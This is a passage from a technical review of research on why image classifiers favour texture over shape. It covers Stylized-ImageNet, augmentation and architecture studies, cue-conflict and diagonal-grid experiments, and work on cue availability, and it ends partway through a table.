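If ImageNet allows a network to succeed with local patterns, a dataset that does not should produce a different preference. Geirhos and colleagues made one, called Stylized-ImageNet, by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting from a collection of 79,434. They used a faster kind of style transfer, partly because the iterative method would have taken far too long, and partly so that the training and test images would not come from the same technique. For each map that a network computes from the photograph, this method replaces the mean and standard deviation with those of the painting:

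$$\hat{X}_i = \sigma_i^{\text{painting}}\,\frac{X_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} + \mu_i^{\text{painting}}$$

A second network turns the altered maps back into an image. The contours largely survive, while the surface texture and most of the colours come from the painting.

The images keep their labels, but the program picks paintings without regard to them. The same brushwork is as likely to cover a lemon as a tomato, so surface texture no longer helps to predict the category. Results from BagNets confirmed that local patterns were much less useful in these images. With 9-pixel patches, top-five accuracy was 70.0% for a network trained and tested on ImageNet, but 10.0% for one trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. With 33-pixel patches it fell from 86.4% to 48.9%, and for a full ResNet-50 only from 92.9% to 79.0%. The full network must therefore have benefited considerably from relations across more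 than 33 pixels. Plenty of local shape remained, however, since 33-pixel patches still gave the right answer in the top five nearly half the time.

After training on Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50 chose shape in 81% of cue-conflict decisions, up from 22%. AlexNet and VGG-16 also moved towards shape. The same architecture can therefore favour texture or shape depending on its training data, so convolution alone does not force a network to follow texture.

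Geirhos and colleagues also wrote that the texture bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". Their experiment does not quite establish this. Shape and texture both predict the label in ordinary photographs, and the networks' preference for texture could come from the architecture, the objective, the augmentation or the optimiser, as well as from any advantage texture has in the images themselves. In Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer predicts the label, so training strongly favours shape in any network able to learn it. The result shows that a CNN can learn to prefer shape, but leaves open whether CNNs have a bias of their own when both cues predict the label.

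Geirhos and colleagues started the stylised network from weights already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, found that such weights contain more shape information than the network's preference for texture suggests. They took a smaller CNN trained on ordinary photographs and used stylised images to retrain only the few parameters that rescale and shift its feature maps. Its shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network had already learned features that respond to shape but had given them little weight.

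### Accuracy and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues also reported that a stronger preference for shape made networks more accurate and more robust. They compared four versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, on detection (drawing boxes around objects) and on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy, first choice (%) | Detection score (higher is better) | Corruption error (lower is better) |
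|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The second row shows the network that chose shape 81% of the time. It was 16 points less accurate on photographs than the standard network and no better at detection. On corrupted images, it handled noise better but most kinds of blur worse, and was slightly worse overall. In a separate set of distortions, including noise, low contrast and scrambled frequencies, it beat the standard network on almost everything except blur. But the improvements in the table all come from mixing the two datasets, so they could be due to more varied training images rather than to shape.

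Mummadi and colleagues tested that alternative by training CNNs on 20 ImageNet categories with different kinds of altered images, including edge maps, which keep the contours of a photograph and remove its texture without adding a new style. The network trained with edge maps gave 46 shape answers on 100 cue-conflict images, against 34 for the one trained with stylised photographs and 11 for the one trained on photographs alone. It was also the least accurate of the three on corrupted images, at 62.0%, compared with 77.6% for stylised photographs and 64.7% for plain ones. It should have been the most accurate if a preference for shape made networks robust. The best result, 79.0%, came from a network trained with images that blended photographs with stylised edges, which gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles works as a strong augmentation and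 that the preference for shape is a by-product, which explains both sets of results better.

### Whether the learned shape is global

A network can label the cat with elephant skin "cat" because of its overall outline or because of one pointed ear. In 2020, Baker, Lu and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in *Local features and global shape information in object classification*. They retrained CNNs to tell outline circles from squares, then tested them on large circles made of little corners and large squares made of little arcs. AlexNet classified six of the eight images by their small pieces, labelling every square made of arcs a circle.

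They then repeated the test with a ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on stylised images. It classified nearly everything as a circle except true squares, rectangles and right triangles, and they found little evidence that it used global shape. But this was the version in the last row of the table, whose final training was on ordinary photographs, and the network with the 81% preference might have done better.

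Baker and colleagues also retrained AlexNet on circles and squares made of stars, squiggles and other pieces, so that the pieces no longer predicted the answer. The retrained network classified six of the eight test images by their overall form, but further tests found no sensitivity to how the pieces were arranged. In their 2023 paper, they suggest that convolution itself may cause this limitation. A filter adds up particular values in a particular neighbourhood, whereas squareness is a relation between parts, whatever they are made of. If they are right, training data can shift a CNN from relying on texture to relying on shape, but mostly on local shape.

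### Why shape can beat colour and lose to texture

Ritter and colleagues had found that Inception relied more on shape than on colour. Geirhos and colleagues found that GoogLeNet, the first version of the Inception design, relied more on texture than on shape. Both findings can be true, because texture and colour are separate cues. A network that relies mostly on texture, somewhat on shape and little on colour would produce both results. Ritter and colleagues could not have detected this ranking, because they did not test texture against shape.

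The networks tested by Geirhos and colleagues recognised objects almost as well in greyscale as in colour, which supports ranking colour low among the cues they use. Colour mattered more in two other studies. Kubilius and colleagues saw accuracy on drawings drop by about 15 points in greyscale, and the silhouettes used by Baker and colleagues became much harder to recognise in red or white. Both sets of images had little or no natural texture, which may have given colour more influence than it has in photographs.

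## 2019–2020: how augmentation, objective and architecture change the preference

Training on Stylized-ImageNet showed that a CNN can learn to prefer shape, but not why an ordinary CNN prefers texture. Hermann and colleagues were the first to try to measure how much each factor contributes to this preference. They varied the crops, other augmentations, objective and architecture, and tested each network on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. As before, a score above 50% indicates a preference for shape.

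### Learning shape when the labels require it

If convolution made shape hard to learn, a CNN should need more images or more time to learn shape labels than texture labels. To test this, the team trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images that had both a shape label and a texture label. One copy of each network learned to name the shape and another the texture, using between 5% and 100% of the training images.

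They used three sets of images. The first was the cue-conflict set. The second contained Navon figures, large letters made of small copies of a different letter, where the large letter counted as the shape and the small one as the texture. The third contained ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and motion blur, where the object counted as the shape and the corruption as the texture.

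On the Navon figures, both networks learned shape at least as accurately as texture, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less time to do so. This is the fairest of the three comparisons, because both cues use the same 26 letters. In the other sets, one cue may be harder to recover. For example, people naming the textures in the cue-conflict images got only 14.2% right, when guessing would give 6.25%. As a check, the team also trained a BagNet with 17-pixel patches, which cannot relate distant parts of an image. As expected, it learned texture better than shape on both the cue-conflict images and the Navon figures.

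Hermann and colleagues conclude that the texture preference comes from training on ImageNet rather than from the inductive biases of CNNs. The experiment supports the weaker claim that CNNs readily learn shape when only shape predicts the label. Like the result with Stylized-ImageNet, it doesn't show which cue they prefer when both shape and texture predict the label. The small letters in a Navon figure are also shapes, so that test compares large shapes with small ones rather than shape with textures such as fur or brickwork.

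### Crops that remove the outline

The random crops used in standard ImageNet training can reduce a photograph of a lemon to a patch of peel. Almost every crop contains some of the object's surface but few contain its whole outline, so cropping makes texture a more reliable cue than shape. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training four CNNs with random crops and again with centre crops.

| Network | Score, random crops (%) | Score, centre crops (%) | ImageNet accuracy, random → centre (%) |
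|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2 | 37.5 | 56.4 → 50.7 |
| VGG16 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 71.8 → 62.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 28.4 | 76.6 → 70.7 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1 | 27.9 | 80.3 → 77.3 |

All four networks moved towards shape but still preferred texture, and all became less accurate. Raising the minimum size of the random crops from 8% to 64% of the image also moved ResNet-50 towards shape and lowered its accuracy.

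### Noise, blur and colour distortion

Most ImageNet photographs show well-lit scenes, whereas people see objects under far more varied conditions. Hermann and colleagues therefore tested whether more variation in the images' appearance would make a model favour shape. They trained ResNet-50 with six augmentations, one at a time, each applied to a random half of the images. The supplementary material for *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias* gives the results for ResNet-50 with centre crops, which remove the effect of random cropping, and no mirror flips.

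| Augmentation | Score, centre crops (%) | Score, random crops (%) | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 19.5 | 69.7 |
| Rotation by quarter turns | 19.1 | 19.4 | 70.7 |
| Cutout (hiding a random square) | 20.3 | 21.4 | 71.5 |
| Sobel filter (edge map) | 25.1 | 24.8 | 52.4 |
| Blur | 29.6 | 25.2 | 68.6 |
| Colour distortion | 33.3 | 25.8 | 69.9 |
| Noise | 42.2 | 30.7 | 67.7 |

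Noise adds a random value to every pixel. This hides the small differences between neighbouring pixels that make up the texture of fur or lemon peel. An outline extends over many pixels, so a network can still detect it by combining evidence along its length. Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, which removes fine patterns and leaves large forms.

Colour distortion makes hue an unreliable cue. Plain colour is separate from both shape and texture, so it is less obvious why this should favour shape. A likely reason is that style transfer copies the grey of the elephant skin along with its wrinkles, which makes a network that relies on colour more likely to answer "elephant".

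The other three augmentations did not have this effect with centre crops. Cutout hides both outline and surface. Rotation changes the orientation of an outline, while many textures look similar at any angle, which may explain rotation's lower score. A Sobel filter keeps the edges of an animal's individual hairs as well as its outline.

A gap of three points in the table could come from a minor training detail or from chance, since a ResNet-50 with centre crops scored 28.4% with mirror flips and 25.2% without them. Noise has a much larger effect, but only about half of it comes from additional shape answers. With noise, the network gave the shape category for 23.2% of images instead of 15.2%, which alone would have raised the score to about 34%. The rest of the rise came from a drop in texture answers from 45.1% to 31.7%.

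The team then combined the augmentations, starting from the ResNet-50 with random crops and a score of 19.5%. Colour distortion raised the score to 25.8%, blur to 30.7% and noise to 36.1%. Keeping at least 64% of the image in every crop raised it to 48.7%. Altering three-quarters of the images instead of half raised it to 55.2%, and training three times as long raised it to 62.2%. The last two networks preferred shape, although neither was trained on stylised images.

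Hermann and colleagues call these effects additive, which is only roughly true. Noise added 11.2 points alone but 5.4 after colour distortion and blur, perhaps because blur had already damaged the same fine patterns. Across the whole series, shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of images. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

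Later work supports the effect of damaging texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* compares a baseline ResNet-50 with five others trained on images with distorted textures. The five preferred shape significantly more strongly, both on the old cue-conflict images and on a new test that does not use style transfer. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a much larger effect of noise. Its ResNet-50's shape preference rose from 21% to 78% after training with the kind of noise used to train image-generating diffusion models. But that experiment also added noise to the test images, which would have hidden some of their texture, so the network's own preference may have changed less than the score.

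### Objectives without labels

ImageNet's labels, which include many dog breeds, could also encourage reliance on texture. Hermann and colleagues therefore tested networks trained without labels. These networks could not classify images on their own, so the researchers froze each network's convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top with ImageNet labels.

Among the ResNet-50 networks, the supervised one scored 21.9%, one trained to recognise how an image had been rotated scored 32.3%, and one trained with BigBiGAN, a method that also learns to generate images, scored 31.9%. SimCLR, the contrastive method that matches two altered views of a photograph, reached 37.0%, but its views include colour distortion and blur. A supervised network trained with the same augmentations scored 40.4%, so augmentation can account for SimCLR's entire advantage over ordinary supervised training.

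The training objective can still affect shape bias. An AlexNet trained to predict image rotation had a shape bias of 47.0%, compared with 29.8% for a supervised AlexNet trained with the same crops and flips. Most of the difference came from texture answers, which fell from 41.2% to 24.3% of images, while shape answers rose only from 17.5% to 21.6%. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a texture that looks the same from every angle doesn't help a model tell which way up an image is.

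In a separate experiment with 16 categories, larger optimiser steps during training also produced higher scores, which ranged from roughly 15% to 30% across the settings. Larger steps make training more erratic, which the team suggests may act like noise in the images.

### Changes of architecture

AlexNet and VGG16, trained with the same settings and random crops, scored 28.2% and 11.2%. Apart from any chance variation between training runs, this gap must come from the networks' design. Replacing every convolutional layer in ResNet-50 with attention made little difference, lowering the score from 23.2% to 20.2%. The attention covered only a small neighbourhood, so this result may not hold for a ViT, whose attention spans the whole image.

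The team also tested three CORnet models, whose design imitates the primate visual system. They scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, so this design did not reliably produce a human-like preference for shape.

Among 16 high-performing architectures trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones had higher scores. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) found the reverse among 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, where those with higher scores were less accurate on ImageNet. A better architecture may extract more shape information without losing texture, whereas training that damages texture removes a cue that helps on ordinary photographs.

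Hermann and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training images matter most. Their combined augmentations produced the largest change, about 43 points, but the largest single changes from augmentation, objective and architecture were almost equal. Noise added 17 points with centre crops, the rotation task added 17 to AlexNet, and AlexNet and VGG16 differed by 17. The totals are not a fair comparison because the team combined several augmentations but never combined the most favourable objective with the most favourable architecture.

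The later ResNet-50s provide stronger evidence that training influences the preference, since their scores ranged from 13% to 81% with an identical architecture. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) produced extremes in both directions by training networks on stylised images to favour shape and on images with shuffled patches to favour texture. Training images can therefore override any preference the architecture contributes, but the architecture may still contribute substantially when the images leave both cues intact.

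### Encoding a cue and using it

A network can contain information about a cue without using it in its answers. Hermann and colleagues tested for this by decoding. They froze a trained network and trained a simple classifier to predict an image's shape or texture from the outputs of one hidden layer. This classifier only computes weighted sums, so if it succeeds, the layer must already contain the information in an accessible form.

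A ResNet-50 gave the shape category for 15.7% of cue-conflict images and the texture category for 44.9%. A separate classifier applied to the activations of its last convolutional layer identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%. In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture, at 77.9% against 65.6%, although AlexNet's answers also favoured texture. Some of the preference must therefore arise after these layers, in how the networks weight shape and texture information.

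Shape became harder to decode in the final stages of both networks. In ResNet-50, this happened at the final averaging step, which discards the information about position that an outline depends on.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tests how much reweighting alone can achieve by keeping the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and retraining only the last layer on stylised images. The score rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained fully on stylised images. Reweighting existing features thus produced about a fifth of the full effect, and the rest required changes in earlier layers.

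### Where a network encodes shape

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, examined which layers contain shape information. They repainted photographs with five textures each and formed two kinds of pairs. One kind showed the same photograph in two textures, and the other showed different objects in the same texture. If a unit (one of the numbers in a layer) responds similarly to both images in same-photograph pairs, it probably encodes shape. If it does so in same-texture pairs, it probably encodes texture. With ρ as the correlation between the unit's two responses, and assuming that these responses follow a bell curve, the information they share is at least

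$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$$

The team used these correlations to estimate what share of each layer's units encodes each cue. In an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the share for shape rose from 12.5% in the first of five stages to 17.0% in the last, while the share for texture fell from 42.2% to 33.8%. Training on stylised images barely changed the shares in the first three stages, but in the last stage it raised the share for shape to 26.2% and lowered the share for texture to 23.3%.

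These estimates are useful for comparing networks but should not be taken as literal counts. The method classifies 276 of the 2,048 units in the last stage of a BagNet with 9-pixel patches as encoding shape, compared with 349 in ResNet-50. That BagNet cannot process a whole outline, so much of what the method counts as shape must be local.

For a more direct test, Islam and colleagues froze each network and trained a few extra layers to mark which pixels belonged to an object. The score was the overlap between the marked and true regions divided by their combined area. "Shape" here means only the silhouette. Features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 79.8%, close to the 82.2% of a network trained entirely for this task. Features from a randomly initialised network already scored 58.0%, so ImageNet training supplied only part of this ability. The network learned that part early, reaching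 97% of its final score within the first 10 of 90 passes through the data.

Locating an object's silhouette is easier than identifying its category. With a single extra layer, features from the third stage scored 59.6% for silhouettes, but only 10.9% when each pixel also needed the right category. Features from the fifth stage scored 70.6% and 50.9%. On stylised test images, even the network trained on such images scored only 26.4% for categories, compared with 60.3% for silhouettes. A network may therefore encode where an object's boundary lies without linking that boundary to the object's category.

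### Whether augmentation counts as data or as a prior

Hermann and colleagues attribute the apparent difference between people and CNNs mainly to "differences in the data that they see". But they did not collect new photographs, and they chose how to alter the existing ones. In that respect, augmentation is a prior that reaches the network through its training images rather than its design.

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured how far augmentation can stand in for real images. If f(n) is the accuracy from n images without augmentation, and g(n) the accuracy from n images with it, then the augmentation is worth

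$$f^{-1}(g(n)) - n$$

extra images. For a small ResNet on a ten-category dataset, a varied mixture of augmentations was worth about 100,000 extra images when the network had 50,000 real ones. Its value then fell as the number of real images grew. On corrupted test images, however, strong augmentation was worth more than almost any number of additional ordinary photographs, because those photographs did not contain the missing kinds of variation.

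The variation in training images also seems to matter more than their number for shape and texture, which Geiping and colleagues did not test. Gavrikov and Keuper report that a ResNet-50 trained with 100 million additional images scored 21%, the same as their baseline. One trained on ImageNet with a strong combination of augmentations scored 52%.

Unlike a built-in prior, a preference learned through augmentation can disappear with further training. In the retraining experiments, a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised images scored 34.7%, but a version that then trained on ordinary ImageNet again scored 20.5%, slightly below the standard network. Other learned invariances can persist. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes networks that learned to recognise both ordinary images and negatives, in which light and dark are reversed, and kept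 this ability after further training on only the ordinary images of another dataset. The starting weights acted much like a prior for the second dataset, although they were learned from data.

Engineers also choose to use random crops, so the standard ResNet-50's 19.5% does not measure the effect of ImageNet's photographs alone. With centre crops and no flips or other augmentation, the network still scored only 25.2%, so random cropping strengthens the preference for texture but cannot be its only cause. The photographs, the labels and the network all remain possible causes, and separating them requires training images in which shape and texture predict the label equally well.

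## 2020–2026: what networks choose when two cues predict equally well

In ordinary photographs, nobody controls whether a lemon's outline or its peel better predicts the label. From 2020, several teams therefore made training images in which two or more cues predict the label equally well. If a network trained on these images still favours one cue, it cannot be because that cue was right more often.

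### Training on the diagonal of a grid

For example, four colours and four shapes make 16 combinations, and the training images might show only four of them: red circles labelled 1, green triangles labelled 2, blue squares labelled 3 and yellow stars labelled 4. A network can label all of these correctly by colour alone or by shape alone. The other twelve combinations, such as a red star, appear only in the test. A network that labels the red star 1 has used its colour, and one that labels it 4 has used its shape. Labels 2 and 3 match neither cue.

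Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, score a network on the whole grid once for each cue. With K cues that each have L values, the accuracy for cue k is

$$A_k = L^{-K}\sum_{c} P\big(f(x_c) = c_k\big)$$

Here c runs over the cells of the grid, c with subscript k is the value of cue k in that cell, f(x) is the network's answer to an image from the cell, and P is the probability that the answer matches the cue value. A network that relies only on colour matches the colour in all 16 cells but the shape in only the four diagonal cells, so it scores 100% for colour and 25% for shape. A network that follows colour in nine of the off-diagonal cells and shape in the other three scores 13/16 (81%) for colour and 7/16 (44%) for shape. Unlike the usual cue-conflict score, these figures also fall when an answer matches neither cue.

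The design makes the cues equally predictive, but not equally easy to detect. Pure red and pure green are easier to tell apart than two shades of orange, and a circle is easier to tell from a star than from an octagon. A preference found with this design therefore depends on the colours and shapes chosen as well as on the network.

### An order that reverses ImageNet's

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images that each showed one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. Each shape fitted within a 128-pixel square and was tilted and placed at random in a 224-pixel image. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels was enough to identify any texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on 4,900 images in which two cues always went together and the third varied freely. They did not crop the images, so cropping could not have favoured texture.

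They then measured how well a simple classifier could decode each cue from the networks' upper layers. When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from AlexNet. Shape was much harder to decode, and in some layers harder than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to decode than texture. The order was the same in ResNet-50.

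ImageNet-trained networks show the opposite order, preferring texture to shape and shape to colour. Part of the difference could come from the measure, since an ImageNet-trained AlexNet classifies mostly by texture even though shape is easier to decode from it. ResNet-50 provides better evidence because its order reverses even when the measure is decoding. Texture was easier to decode than shape from its last convolutional layer after training on ImageNet, but harder after training on these drawings. The test images also differed, but the result makes it unlikely that the architecture alone sets the order.

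The order did match how well each cue could be decoded from the networks before training. Colour was perfectly decodable from both untrained networks, shape less so, and texture least. Even a filter with random weights responds differently to red and blue, and averaging its responses over the image preserves the difference. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that testing an untrained network is a way to predict, with little compute, which cue it will use after training.

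A network can rely more on an easy cue than on a more predictive one. In a second experiment, the inputs were rows of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 digits contained an easy cue, which a weighted sum could detect. The other 16 contained a hard cue, which depended on combinations of digits, so no single digit was informative. The hard cue matched the label in 90% of the 256 training examples. A small fully connected network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched the label in 80%.

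### Colour wins in three architectures

Scimeca and colleagues tested whether such preferences depend on the design of the network. They added colour to DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background. The cues were colour, shape, scale and orientation, with three values each. They trained a fully connected network, a small CNN (ResNet-20) and a ViT ten times each, from different starting weights.

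The fully connected network, the ViT and ResNet-20 all scored close to 100% for colour. The first two scored about 33% for every other cue, which is what a network that uses only colour would score. ResNet-20's scores were slightly less extreme. When colour no longer predicted the label, scale became the dominant cue, ahead of shape.

The fully connected network also prefers colour, so convolution is not necessary for this preference. ImageNet networks, however, prefer shape over colour. If colour is so easy to learn, something in their ordinary training must counteract the preference for it. The most likely causes are the photographs, which show objects such as cars and cups in many colours, and augmentations that shift colour.

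The team repeated the test with photographs of faces, using age, gender and ethnicity as cues with two values each. All three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. Scimeca and colleagues link the reliance on ethnicity to skin colour, although the experiment did not separate skin colour from other facial features. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' accuracy on the diagonal, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue. In photographs, the diagonal design can equalise only labelled cues.

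### Why training finds the simple rule

Scimeca and colleagues use the loss landscape to explain why training so rarely ends at a shape rule. Each point in this landscape is a possible setting of the network's weights, and its height is the penalty on the training images. Training moves downhill, and on the diagonal images both a colour rule and a shape rule reach the bottom.

To get networks that followed the less favoured cues, the team trained ResNet-20 on the full grid, labelled by one cue at a time. They then measured the loss around each solution, using only the diagonal images. The colour solution was in a broad, flat region of the loss landscape, and the orientation solution was in a narrow valley.

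Next, they moved each network away from its solution by randomly changing its weights, then retrained it on the diagonal for 50 passes through the data. Networks that started near the colour solution returned to it even after large changes. Networks that started near the other solutions switched to colour more often as the changes grew. The size of the change needed to make a network switch indicates the size of the solution's *basin of attraction*, the region from which training leads to that solution.

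The team also estimated how complex each cue is. They trained ResNet-20s of different widths and recorded how many weights a network needed to label at least 99% of the training images correctly by that cue.

| Cue | Weights needed | Rank by preference | Rank by size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

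The order of complexity matches the order of preference exactly, while the basins swap scale and shape. Earlier theoretical work offers a reason for the link. If someone picks a network's weights at random, the probability of obtaining a particular function f has an approximate upper limit:

$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

K(f) is the length of the shortest description of the function, and a and b are constants. The limit falls exponentially as functions become more complex, so far more settings of the weights produce simple rules than complicated ones. If a simple rule and a complex rule both fit the images, training is therefore more likely to find the simple one.

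This plausibly explains colour's advantage, but a cue's simplicity may also depend on the architecture. The weight counts come from versions of a single CNN, and another architecture might need few weights for a cue that is hard for ResNet-20. All three designs prefer colour, which suggests only that colour is simple for those three.

### Availability against predictivity

If ease of detection matters, networks should rely on a cue that is easy enough to detect even when it is less reliable than another. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off between a cue's reliability, which they call *predictivity*, and how easily it can be extracted, which they call *availability*.

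Their simplest data contained two cues, each a single number that tended to be positive for one category and negative for the other. They multiplied each cue by its own factor and spread both over an input of 100 values. A larger factor made a cue more available without changing how well it predicted the label. They then compared the trained network with the statistically best classifier, which weights each cue by how well it predicts the label, and counted any extra reliance on the more available cue as bias.

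When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured the more available cue even if it was right less often. In one test, that cue was right 85% of the time and its availability factor was 64 times that of the other cue. Deeper networks were more biased towards it.

Linear networks, which compute only weighted sums, were nearly unbiased. The bias appeared with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and are standard in CNNs. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues also derived this difference mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If a is the availability of a cue and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity, the ReLU network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

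$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

For cues that are right 85% and 90% of the time, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so the less reliable cue dominates once it is about 1.24 times as available. A linear network has no such threshold, because it is equally sensitive to both cues whatever their availability. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size. But it doesn't depend on filters, pooling or patches, so a preference for more available cues can arise in a network with no built-in knowledge of images.

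In images, availability can mean size. The team trained ResNet-18, another CNN, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The network favoured the colour of the larger object. When that object was four times as available as the other, the network favoured its colour even if that colour was the less reliable cue.

This may explain the preference for texture. The pits of a lemon's peel repeat across the whole fruit, while its outline occupies only a thin band of pixels. Burgert and colleagues similarly argue that in the standard cue-conflict images, the texture covers the whole picture and so gives a stronger signal than the shape.

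Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found a similar effect with backgrounds. They trained ResNet-18 to classify birds in composite photographs where the type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time. The more often the background also matched the label, the more errors the network made on birds in front of the wrong background. This effect was much larger than the best possible classifier would show. Accuracy on these birds rose when the team shrank the visible background or removed its colour.

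### Striped squares and dotted circles

Kayyam (2026) uses a very small version of the diagonal design and reaches a different conclusion. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, the conference presentation of a position paper, Kayyam argues that purely convolutional networks are texture-biased by design and that more data or augmentation will not change this. The abstract of the paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, is more cautious and attributes the bias to architecture "rather than data or optimization alone".

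The training set had 5,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels. Every square contained stripes and every circle contained dots, so shape or texture alone was enough to tell the categories apart. The objects varied in size and position. Kayyam trained a CNN, a fully connected network, a ViT and a sparse CNN, which limits how many of its units are active. Kayyam used no augmentation or regularisation and averaged the results over ten runs.

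The four test conditions were:

- both cues together, as in training
- conflicting cues, with dotted squares and striped circles
- texture only, with stripes or dots filling the whole image
- shape only, with a neutral surface

Every model was almost perfect when the cues agreed, but accuracy measured by shape fell sharply when they conflicted because the predictions followed texture. Accuracy was consistently higher with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam notes that the sparse CNN relied less on texture than the other models and did substantially better with conflicting cues and with shape alone.

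Kayyam attributes the preference for texture to two features of CNNs. Small filters favour local patterns, and pooling discards the positions that define a shape. The fully connected network has neither feature, and Kayyam included it because, with no spatial bias, its "texture reliance must emerge from data alone". If it also follows texture, then by that reasoning the training images are enough to produce the preference. The ViT is a weaker control because, as Kayyam points out, its patches could also favour local patterns.

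Texture is much more available than shape in these drawings. A square 12 pixels wide and a circle of the same width differ by only about 31 pixels, all near the corners, whereas the stripes or dots fill the entire object. The texture-only test increases this advantage because the texture covers the whole image. Kayyam chose this to avoid revealing a shape, but it makes the comparison with the shape-only test uneven. Training was also short, at about 200 weight updates, which favours whichever cue a network learns first.

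CNNs give the opposite result with other drawings. Hermann and Lampinen, who used much larger shapes, found that shape was easier to decode than texture when both predicted the label. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith had also shown that CNNs learn shape labels at least as easily as texture labels when the two conflict. Kayyam responds to such evidence by arguing that training can change a network's behaviour without giving it a genuine representation of global shape. That is possible, and Baker and colleagues' tests with jagged outlines support it. But the squares and circles test only which cue a CNN prefers when both are available, not whether it can represent global shape.

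### Architecture still affects the strength of a preference

The sparse CNN is Kayyam's best evidence that design matters, because it was trained on the same images and with the same objective as the ordinary CNN. However, the effect of the design change also depended on the images, since the improvement did not carry over to versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) with added textures. Kayyam accepts that suppressing local activity is not the same as building a representation of global shape.

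In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small CNN and a small ViT to name four shapes in images where the texture, one of four, strongly predicted the shape. When shape and texture conflicted, the CNN followed texture 87.9% of the time and the ViT 93.7%. A CNN of the same design that first trained on shapes with random textures followed texture only 10.2% of the time.

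On handwritten digits filled with patterns, architecture made more difference. After early training in which the pattern always matched the digit, the CNN followed the pattern 90.1% of the time and a small attention network 40.1%. Park and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on ten fixed inputs, including raw pixels and features from several CNNs and ViTs. When the pattern predicted the digit perfectly, these classifiers followed the pattern 97.5% of the time on average. For the average to be that high, each classifier must have followed the pattern at least 75% of the time, including the one that received raw pixels and used no neural network.

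Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, used position as the extra cue. They added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to each training image, at a position set by the image's category, and tested networks with and without the square. Across four datasets, the ViT lost the most accuracy without the square, the fully connected network lost less and the CNN lost the least. This is consistent with the fact that many CNNs discard position at the end of the network. A built-in prior can therefore make one cue less available, but a CNN that resists a position cue may still rely on texture.

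### From small drawings to photographs

These experiments show that networks favour easy cues even without convolution. They cannot establish which cue is easiest in ImageNet, because the order changes from one set of drawings to another. The cues in ImageNet are also unequally predictive, imperfect and mostly unlabelled. Like other cue-conflict tests, the diagonal test measures which cue dominates when cues disagree, rather than how much ordinary recognition depends on each, a limitation that *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) describes.

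Adding an artificial cue to real photographs is a useful intermediate step. *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks* did this early on with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and found that plain CNNs lacked the shape bias of human vision. Park and colleagues laid a texture over each photograph in the same collection and varied how often the texture matched the label, while the object always matched.

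The table shows how often two kinds of model chose the object and how often they chose the texture when the two conflicted. One kind was a simple classifier trained on raw pixels or on the frozen features of six networks pretrained on other images. The other was a CNN trained from scratch.

| Texture matched the label | Fixed inputs: object / texture (%) | CNNs from scratch: object / texture (%) |
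|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time (chance) | 56.9 / 4.9 | 30.5 / 6.8 |
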